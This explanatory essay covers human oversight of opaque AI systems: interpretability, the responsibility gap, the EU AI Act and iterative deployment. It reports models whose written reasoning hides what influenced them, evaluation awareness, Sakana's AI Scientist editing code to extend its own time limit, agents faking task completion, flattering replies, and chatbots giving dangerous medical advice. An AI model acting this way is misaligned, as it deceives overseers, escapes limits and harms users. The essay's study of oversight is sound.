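# Human oversight of AI systems that cannot be explained or held to account

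## What it means that an AI system cannot be explained or held to account

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system in use and intervenes to reduce risk. People have long overseen aircraft, power stations and one another, mostly by finding out why failures happened and holding someone responsible for them. Both are harder with the AI systems behind today's chatbots. These are *opaque systems*, meaning that nobody, including the developer, can trace their outputs to reasons that a person can check. They also lack *accountability*, the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, because nobody can punish a chatbot, sue it or make it answer for what it did.

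A medical case shows the difficulty on a small scale. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. The cause was sodium bromide, which he had bought online and used in place of table salt for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He hallucinated, tried to escape from the hospital and stayed there for three weeks, but recovered. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about the purpose.

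Why did the chatbot produce such advice, and who answers for it?

### Opacity, secrecy and complexity

The doctors could not tell what the man had read because they had no copy of his conversation. Missing records are a common problem. CBS News, in *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), quoted researchers at Binghamton University who complain that no record of harmful AI guidance exists outside the platform that gave it. In another case, far more of the conversation was available. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged her to reduce her medication before her death. The New York Times read more than 270,000 messages between Wan and the chatbot, as Mint reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026).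 Messages like these can show what the chatbot wrote, but not why the system produced one reply rather than another.

The reason lies in how developers make these systems. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a network of simple arithmetical units joined by billions of numbers called weights. Text enters as numbers, each layer of units multiplies what it receives by its weights and passes the result on, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next fragment of text. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody writes a rule about bromide at any point in this process. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of such networks, states that "we specify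 how models learn, but not what they learn". The bromide advice may come from texts on chemistry or cleaning, where one salt can replace the other, but the system contains no entry that would confirm this guess.

Opacity differs from secrecy, in which a firm withholds what it knows, because a system can remain opaque even after full disclosure. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, but inspecting every number in these open-weight models does not show why a model gave a particular reply.

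Ordinary complexity is different from opacity. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias compared neural networks with the older expert systems, which draw conclusions from written rules, such as rules for diagnosing faults in a motor. The programmer of an expert system may lose track of the order in which it applies its rules, but a specialist can still find a bad rule and correct it. A neural network has no such list of rules. Matthias concluded that people can infer what a network has learned only from outside, by feeding it test patterns and watching the output. That conclusion is now too strong, because researchers have since learned to see some of what happens inside. How much they can see determines how far opacity is permanent rather than a result of immature tools.

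### What explanation methods can show

The most direct approach is *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. By mid-2024, researchers could extract "features", internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, from models with billions of weights. They can also trace how features combine to produce an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known example, in which researchers traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. They found features for ordinary addition working alongside something like a lookup table, which covered cases such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup table.

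So the methods can expose a real mechanism, at least for a small, well-chosen task, but they cannot yet fully explain an arbitrary reply on demand. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list open problems including incompleteness, difficulty of scaling, and extracted features that change when researchers repeat the extraction from a different random starting point. They also warn of false confidence, since a partial explanation may look complete.

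An easier approach is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique known as *chain of thought*. The text is easy to read, and writing it often improves the answer, but it may not describe what caused the answer. Barez and colleagues consider an explanation faithful only if each step matters to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the steps, no critical cause is missing, and the reasoning is sound. Written reasoning can fail each of these conditions. In one set of experiments they review, researchers included an answer in the question as a hint. Models usually adopted the hint, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and other researchers have cautioned that tests with hints can overstate the problem.

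Many current models produce a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in open-weight models that had received misleading hints. Someone who read only the answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the thinking text mentioned the hint's influence, and in 11.8% of cases neither text mentioned it. The thinking text is therefore well worth reading, but it can also leave out what influenced the answer.

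Explanation may also have a limit that better tools will not remove. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that four conditions cannot hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that humans can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation to the system's behaviour. A completely faithful explanation of a system that performs well in a complex environment would be too long for people to follow. The proof rules out the full account that people sometimes have in mind when they ask for an AI system to be "explainable", but it allows partial explanations that are accurate on a specific question, such as whether a diagnosis was based on the tumour or on a mark at the edge of the scan.

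### Accountability and the responsibility gap

A chatbot asked to justify its advice will supply a justification, perhaps with an apology. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes the danger as output that looks like an explanation but serves to win approval and need not be true. On his view, a decision should come with a condition under which it would have been different, stated so that a third party can test it. A fluent apology may contain no such condition. The chatbot also risks nothing by apologising, since it has no licence, savings or liberty to lose. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but this is repair rather than punishment.

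If the system cannot be held to account, one looks to the people around it, and this is where Matthias found a responsibility gap. He started from a principle most people accept, that it is just to hold someone responsible only if that person had control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The principle gives clear results for ordinary machines. A man who burns down his house with a candle he used in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual, written or merely understood, separates the user's responsibility from the manufacturer's, because the user gains control by learning from it what the machine will do.

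A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adjusts itself to traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer did not choose this behaviour and could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The users had no control over it either, and blaming the lift is pointless. Matthias used the term *responsibility gap* for the growing class of cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it. He also saw that a human supervisor would often fail to close the gap, because the machine may be too fast to follow or may have information that the supervisor lacks.

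The lift kept learning in the building, whereas the weights of a chatbot's language model usually stay fixed between releases. A developer can therefore test exactly the version that users will get. But each reply depends on the whole conversation before it, and no developer can foresee every conversation, so the chatbot's replies are still unpredictable.

A more serious weakness is that Matthias asked who could have predicted the particular failure. He held that statistical knowledge does not settle the question of responsibility, because knowing how most lifts perform does not guarantee against an error in one of them. He seems to have dismissed such knowledge too quickly. A firm that knows roughly how often its system gives dangerous advice, and releases it anyway, knows the relevant facts and has alternatives, which is all his own principle requires. The responsibility gap is real for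 a single output, but it does not extend to the decisions to train a system in a certain way, release it, describe it to the public and keep it running. People make those decisions, and courts, regulators and customers can hold them and their firms to account.

The lawsuits against OpenAI, whose claims remain unproven, concern decisions of this sort. Wan's parents point to the firm's published rules for its models. According to IBTimes UK, in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, these made the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gave the guidance against regulated medical advice a lower authority. In another case, which Reuters covered in *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it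 as a substitute for medical care. Like the operating manual, this reply passes responsibility to the user, which is fair enough if he can tell good advice from bad, but much less fair if he asked ChatGPT because he couldn't.

### Where people can catch a failure

Before a reply reaches a patient, the system has usually gone through training, use inside the firm, testing and a limited release. It then enters *production*, the live service that real users depend on. Developers may skip or overlap these stages, and they return to them with each new version. Someone could have noticed the bromide advice at any stage.

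In training, developers can remove bad source material or reward replies that ask why someone wants to avoid chloride. Correcting a fault at this stage harms no user, but somebody has to suspect the fault first. During internal use, the firm's own staff find the faults that their usual questions expose, and few of them are trying to avoid chloride. *Pre-deployment testing*, which measures a system's abilities and misbehaviour before users receive it, is a more deliberate search. It includes *red teaming*, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The doctors' check shows that a decisive test can take a single question, but they knew which question to ask only because a patient had been poisoned.

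A limited release exposes real people to an AI system, but fewer than a full release would. In a *staged release*, the developer gives the system first to a small group and then to more people as problems are found and fixed. OpenAI's waiting list for ChatGPT Health, its service for medical questions, is a step toward this. In an *A/B test*, some users get the new version and others the old, and the developer compares their responses.

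An AI system in production answers far more questions than any test can include. Reuters cites an OpenAI report that 40 million users ask ChatGPT health questions every day. A *misbehaviour rate* is the frequency of a defined unwanted behaviour. If the rate for a dangerous reply were 1 per 100,000 responses, a test with 1,000 questions would miss it about 99 times in 100. At one question per user, production would generate some 400 instances a day, and these might go unnoticed. The bromide case surfaced because doctors worked out an unusual diagnosis and the patient, once he was better, mentioned ChatGPT. A firm that notices a problem can order a *rollback*, withdrawing the new version and restoring the previous one, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an update that had made ChatGPT overly flattering.

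The work of overseeing an AI system in production depends on who does it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers of oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report before it affects the patient works in real time. A designer who watches results over many patients and retrains the system works on future cases, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. A man using a chatbot alone at home has only himself to correct it in real time. Gaube and colleagues also warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which fills Matthias's responsibility gap by blaming someone who could not have prevented the harm.

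### Five approaches and what divides them

Developers, regulators and the organisations that use opaque systems have five main ways of keeping them within expected behaviour:

1. They can require an explanation, and decline to rely on outputs that lack one.
2. A human supervisor can watch the system at work, with the authority to stop or override it.
3. Under *iterative deployment*, a developer releases successive systems in steps and uses what it learns in use to correct them and their successors.
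4. Testing before release looks for failures while no user is exposed, so that the developer can fix the system or hold it back.
5. In an *audit*, someone other than the builders assesses the system or its developer against stated criteria.

A firm can use all five, but people disagree about how much to rely on each. Some hold that a system with a good enough record needs no explanation, while others would not let an unexplained output decide anything important. Supervision does little good if the supervisor cannot tell when the system is wrong or has developed *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Tests may mislead if the system behaves differently when tested, which it can do once it has *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell that someone is testing it.

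Approaches to finding an AI system's failures differ most in whether they rely on users in production or on tests and audits beforehand. Users expose the system to a huge number of real conditions, but the failures they find can harm them. Tests and audits spare users that harm, but they delay release and miss failures that testers did not think to look for. The choice depends on which failures each approach detects and how soon, whether anyone can undo the harm, and who bears it.

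## Requiring an explanation, or supervising without one

When a court refuses someone bail or a hospital rules out cancer, the decision changes the course of that person's life, and they can reasonably ask for the reasons. An opaque system does not provide reasons that anyone could check. Some people conclude that such decisions should involve only systems that people can understand. Others think a supervisor can keep a system within bounds by watching what it does and stepping in when necessary, much as a head chef can run a kitchen without knowing how the cooks' brains work.

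### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such decisions should rest on *interpretable models*, whose form lets a person follow how they reach a prediction. An interpretable model may be a short list of rules, or a table of points that someone can add up by hand. Rudin opposes the usual alternative, in which developers train an opaque model, build a simpler one that imitates its predictions, and present the simpler model as an explanation of the original.

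Her main argument is that an explanation added afterwards cannot be completely faithful to the opaque model. If it matched the model in every case, it would be the same model in readable form, and nobody would need the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

Even if a simple model matched every prediction of the system it was meant to explain, it might not show how that system works, because two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of the COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But race is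 correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not. ProPublica had found a pattern in the scores, but COMPAS may or may not use race to compute them. A defendant could object to the pattern or to the use of race, but the remedies would differ.

Explanations of how a network classified an image can be even less informative. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the network's answer, but it doesn't show how the network used them. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map of the evidence that it is a Siberian husky looks nearly identical to the map of the evidence that it is a flute.

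Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tabular data, meaning rows and columns with meaningful entries such as age or number of past arrests. Her claim answers the argument that opaque models are more accurate, and that accuracy matters more than readability when someone's liberty or health is at stake. She compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for a man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and they predict no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS and the three rules had similar error rates.

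CORELS did not get these rules from an expert. It searches for the list that minimises

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when this removes at least one percentage point of error. Trying every possible list would take impossibly long, but mathematical shortcuts let the program find the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

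A short list has practical advantages over a long questionnaire. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge can also see what a short list leaves out. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which they therefore have to consider separately. Being able to interpret a model can also help make it more accurate. When Rudin and her colleagues predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods they tried on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1%, but interpreting the results helped them find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

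COMPAS is a better example of secrecy than of opacity. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says that people could probably understand it if the company published it. Her evidence about opaque models is that standard machine-learning methods also predict new arrests only about as well as interpretable ones. This is good evidence for tabular data, which many bail and credit decisions depend on.

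She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A black box, in her usage, is a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret. A weaker version of the proposal would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and casts doubt on whether any high-stakes decision needs a black box. It traces the habit of using them to the field's origins in tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where a single mistake does little harm.

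### Trusting what works

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring medical AI to be explainable, pointing out that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of use, they are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. These treatments were justified because patients did better on them.

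Doctors have also relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because their theory of the disease implied that this would prevent its return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false. London adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment to a patient's age and other illnesses relies on associations that she may be unable to describe, and another doctor with the same facts might decide differently.

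London argues that if an opaque system detects a disease more accurately than a readable one, a hospital that insists on the readable one will miss cases it could have caught. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He would instead restrict each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, compare it with ordinary care in trials before hospitals adopt it, and keep checking it afterwards.

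Both sides can cite a well-known case about pneumonia. A neural network predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The prediction was correct, but only because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld the treatment that was keeping asthmatic patients alive. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read, so that they could correct the weight it gave to asthma. London thinks they drew the wrong lesson. The network predicted who would die under existing care, and in his view the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. His remedy is to test a system on the decision people will actually use it for.

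He is right about the mistake, but his remedy has a drawback he doesn't discuss. A trial could have exposed the problem with asthma, though perhaps only after some asthmatic patients had gone without intensive care. Someone reading the model could find the problem before a trial began.

London and Rudin disagree less than their language suggests. Rudin's rule forbids a black box only where an interpretable model is equally accurate, and London objects to giving up accuracy. They differ on how often accuracy has to be given up, a factual question whose answer varies by task. Rudin wrote that she had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. London had in mind tasks such as reading medical images. Rudin concedes that opaque networks brought large gains there, although she hopes to build some interpretability into them.

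Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) raise a narrower objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They agree with Rudin that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, and they doubt that current explanation methods can support a decision about an individual patient. They would keep the opaque model, which Rudin would replace, and validate it rigorously on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere. They caution against requiring medical AI to be explainable, presumably because a hospital could then satisfy the rule with an explanation that misleads its doctors.

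They still see uses for explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An example that Rudin cites shows why this could work. Researchers found that a network reading chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the condition of the patient's lungs. A method that reveals such a flaw is valuable even if it is too erratic to explain why the network flagged a particular patient's scan. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still finds explanation methods unstable, inconsistent with one another and only loosely faithful to the models they describe.

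### When there is no readable substitute

Rudin's claim about accuracy does not extend to large language models, because it depends on data already arranged under meaningful headings, which conversations do not have. Nobody has written a list of rules or a points table that can answer medical questions in ordinary language, let alone one that can also draft contracts and correct computer programs. Her proposed ban applies only where an interpretable model does equally well, so it would not cover chatbots.

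Her criticism of explanations still holds, however, and the experiments with hints showed that it also applies to a chatbot's written reasoning. An organisation that accepts her criticism can keep language models out of high-stakes decisions, or use them only for part of the work. A hospital might use a language model to extract facts from a patient's notes, then score those facts with a formula that doctors can read. The doctor could check the scoring, but an error in the extracted facts would still affect the result.

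London's defence does not cover a general chatbot either. Lithium has a dose and a list of conditions doctors may prescribe it for, and he wants similar limits on AI systems. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide was using ChatGPT for a task on which nobody had shown it to be reliable. A general assistant has no interpretable alternative and no fixed task on which to validate it, so neither position alone gives much guidance on using one.

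The remaining option is to have a person check the output before it takes effect. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed the arguments for and against requiring explanations in medical AI, and found a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. How well human oversight works without an explanation then depends largely on what that person is able to do.

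### Four conditions for a supervisor

A supervisor can be present and conscientious and still be useless. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this, they argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. Someone beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone checking a program that ranks university applicants may only need the authority to disregard its ranking and report the problem. The overseer has no causal power if the button is broken or the organisation routinely ignores her objections.

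*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what her interventions would achieve. Her knowledge need not be perfect. To stop a robot arm before it hits a colleague, she has to see where the arm is heading, but she doesn't need to know the calculations that sent it there. An explanation is one way of gaining epistemic access, so people who favour supervision can treat explanations as useful without requiring them.

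*Self-control* means she can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can take this away. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the fault lies with the job.

*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees admissions could instead use his authority to mark down applicants of colour. In a more ordinary case, a hiring manager must find the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. These duties conflict if correcting the ranking means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

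The first three conditions amount to moral responsibility as Sterz and colleagues define it, so appointing a supervisor closes Matthias's responsibility gap only if she meets all three.

The conditions also help identify weak points in a workplace. Suppose a firm makes supervisors file a report whenever they overrule the system. The rule is meant to make them careful, but a supervisor who senses that an output is wrong and cannot say why may let it pass to avoid the report. Reliable systems cause a different problem, since it is rational to pay less attention to a machine that is nearly always right. Sterz and colleagues discuss remedies including training people on examples of the system's errors and having them reach their own view before they see the system's output.

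Another technique refers only the uncertain cases to a person. A program using *conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks this has been more accurate than letting the person choose any answer. The person learns when the system is unsure but not how it works.

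How well people can supervise a system without explanations depends mostly on whether they can recognize a bad output when they see it. A supervisor can see that a robot arm is about to hit someone's head, but a ranking that places a good applicant 40th doesn't look wrong, and she could approve hundreds of such rankings without noticing that they disadvantage one group. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for a supervisor: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to get better results than either would alone. The third requires her to know when to trust the system as well as when to doubt it. Experiments on whether supervisors catch errors have had mixed results.

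### Supervising an agent that edits files

A chatbot's mistake usually has no effect until someone acts on it, but an *AI agent* acts on its own. It takes a goal in plain language, uses a language model to turn it into a plan, and carries out the plan with tools that can open websites, run programs or change files. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied such agents in a computational biology laboratory. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the *goal-plan-execution gap*, because an error can enter when the model makes the plan or when the agent carries it out. They describe three ways of supervising an agent, which differ in when the user steps in.

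Suppose a researcher wants an agent to remove duplicate files from a folder of laboratory results and then update a summary table. *Steering* is what she does before the agent starts. She defines the task, for instance by specifying that two files are duplicates only if their contents match, whatever their names. She sets permissions that let the agent read the whole folder but write only to a copy of the table, and that require it to ask before deleting anything. She also sets limits, such as a maximum running time, and backs up the folder.

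Something outside an AI agent has to enforce its limits. When the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system meant to automate research, some experiments ran past the time allowed. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit doesn't bind an agent that can rewrite it, so the researcher should place hers where the agent has no permission to write.

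*Monitoring* happens while the agent works. She reads its plan, follows its progress and decides whether to approve each deletion. If it starts comparing files by name, she can stop it before it does much damage. A pause button helps only if she can tell what the agent has done and when to press it, and she cannot learn that from a log that scrolls too fast to read. She also cannot approve every step, because an agent that needs permission each time saves her no work.

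*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends fixed points at which a person must decide, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. For example, permanently deleting a file would need approval, but reading one would not. If the agent proves reliable, the user can relax the requirements. The arrangement is sensible, but the good record that justifies fewer checks also makes people worse at those that remain. Passi and Singh point out that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

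*Review*, which Passi and Singh call post-hoc auditing, comes after the work. The researcher compares the folder with her backup, reads the log of the agent's actions and restores anything it should not have deleted. She also has to check how the agent produced the new summary table, because she cannot rely on a plausible total if it came from the wrong files or a method she would reject. In the biology laboratory, agents sometimes appeared to complete a task, but closer review showed they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

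People who work with agents seem to favour steering them and reviewing their work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that the software developers it studied configured their agents before writing any instructions, planned with them and reviewed the results, but did little monitoring in real time. This is reasonable for work on files, because a backup makes most mistakes reversible. It would be a poor way to supervise an agent that sends emails or transfers money, because mistakes found in a review often cannot be undone.

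When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh think this asks too much of users, who cannot steer an agent with settings that do not exist or review actions it did not record. They assign much of the responsibility to builders, who decide what the agent shows and permits, and to the organisations that deploy it, which decide whether anyone has the time and authority to check. If these groups do not make oversight possible, the user is there mainly to take the blame when something goes wrong.

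### Meaningful human control

The conditions so far concern the supervisor and her tools. *Meaningful human control*, an idea that became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons, also includes a requirement for the system itself. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven divided the idea into two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The researcher wants duplicates gone because they clutter her folder, but she has a stronger reason to keep the only copy of a measurement. If two files share a name but hold different measurements, an agent that tracks her reasons will keep both. An agent that deletes one fails the condition, even if she absent-mindedly clicked "approve". *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved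 in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This condition fails if the head of the laboratory ordered everyone to use the agent and no one involved, including the head, understood that it could delete files.

A person can therefore approve every step a system takes without having meaningful control over it. A system could also be under meaningful control while nobody is watching it, as long as it responds to the right reasons and someone with adequate understanding is accountable for it.

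Neither condition requires an explanation of the system's weights. Tracking is the right requirement, but it is difficult to verify in an opaque system because people can judge it mainly by how the system behaves. An agent that has respected the researcher's reasons in a hundred folders may do something else in an unusual one.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to make human oversight compulsory. Article 14 requires it for "high-risk" systems, which are broadly those with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and those in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. A general chatbot that someone uses at home will usually fall outside both groups, as will an agent that tidies a researcher's files.

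As Sterz and colleagues set out, Article 14 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. So far as is appropriate and proportionate in the circumstances, the provider must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
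- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Another provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use such a system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties are closer to supervision than to Rudin's proposal. Article 14 does not prohibit opaque models, and a supervisor can know a system's limitations from test results without knowing what causes them. Sterz and colleagues compare the duties with their own conditions and find that they cover causal power and epistemic access well but hardly address intentions. They also find the list uneven. It specifies a stop button but is vague about understanding, names only automation bias among many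 psychological problems, and never mentions the system's input. A supervisor may need to see that an applicant's file was incomplete before she can judge the ranking. The Act also does not define "effective", so the courts may have to.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but postponed its application. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also moved machinery into a group of products to which Article 14 does not directly apply, so the article no longer directly covers the factory robot with its stop button. Systems already on the market when the duties start will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must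 comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore install hiring software in November 2027 and never come under Article 14, provided the software's design did not change significantly.

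## The case for releasing gradually and learning from users

Under Article 14, supervisors should know the limitations of the system they oversee, but somebody has to discover those limitations first. OpenAI argues that a developer will discover many of them only when people use the system, and therefore favours iterative deployment.

OpenAI set out its reasoning in early 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can match people at all intellectual work, to arrive in a single leap. In that case, the best a developer can do is practise for the leap by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is only a modest step beyond the last, the current system's faults are a good guide to the next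 one's, and the way to find the current system's faults is to put it to use.

According to OpenAI, testing before release cannot replace learning from users, because no fixed set of tests covers everything a system will do. For example, testers are unlikely to have asked a chatbot for a substitute for chloride.

OpenAI also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt. If a developer kept three successive systems to itself and released only the fourth, schools, employers and courts would have to cope with four systems' worth of advances at once, whereas separate releases would have let them learn from each. This is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't address how far apart the releases should be. If all four come within a year, few schools will have adapted to the first before the last arrives.

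### From GPT-2 to a general strategy

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. The company said people might use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", as quoted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which argued for releasing it. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some researchers considered the decision to withhold the model a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

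OpenAI then released GPT-2 in increasing sizes. The February version had 124 million weights, the May version 355 million and the August version 774 million, about half as many as the full model. Outside researchers studied the model between releases. Two of them, working with Cornell University, found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Others examined how terrorists might use the model and whether software could detect its writing. In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said a partner's findings or malicious use of the latest version could change this. OpenAI did go on to release the full model.

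GPT-2 was an imperfect precedent for later releases because OpenAI published the weights. Anyone could keep a copy, so the company could not have withdrawn a version that proved dangerous. From June 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an interface that let customers' programs send text to the model on OpenAI's own computers. This let the company see how people used the model and cut off those who abused it.

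*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that OpenAI had expected mainly political disinformation and malicious software. The hundreds of actors it stopped from misusing GPT-3 had much more varied purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's output, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to suspect that short texts drawing attention to misleading content were the greater risk. Existing academic tests were not much help, since some, for instance, used multiple-choice questions, which do not measure what a model would write when asked for a text.

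These lessons are good evidence that seeing how people use a system reveals things forecasts miss. But they cover only the misuse OpenAI detected, and a skilful disinformation campaign might have gone undetected.

By 2026, iterative deployment had become a principle at OpenAI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), who runs the company, called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but said it had led OpenAI to discover this method. He added that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy, and he expected periods in which developers would have to solve serious safety problems before going further.

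Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2022 lessons, had already objected when the company's 2025 statement gave a similar account of GPT-2. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his reply that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, so its cautious approach was already iterative deployment. He feared that the new account shifted the burden of proof, so that people worried about a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping".

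Brundage's argument is stronger. GPT-2 turned out to do little harm, but nobody could be sure of that in February 2019, and releasing it in stages was a way of finding out. People can also predict a danger correctly but get its timing wrong. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it trained GPT-2, compared such forecasts to sound but badly timed investments in an essay that Willison (2024) discussed in *GPT-2 five years later*.

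### How a gradual release works

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company confines the model to a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside. Staff then use the model for their own work. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added an *alignment* test that a model must pass before even this internal use (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Alignment means how far a model does what people intend and respects the limits they set. Employees are convenient first users because the company can watch what the model does for them and can withdraw it without disrupting customers.

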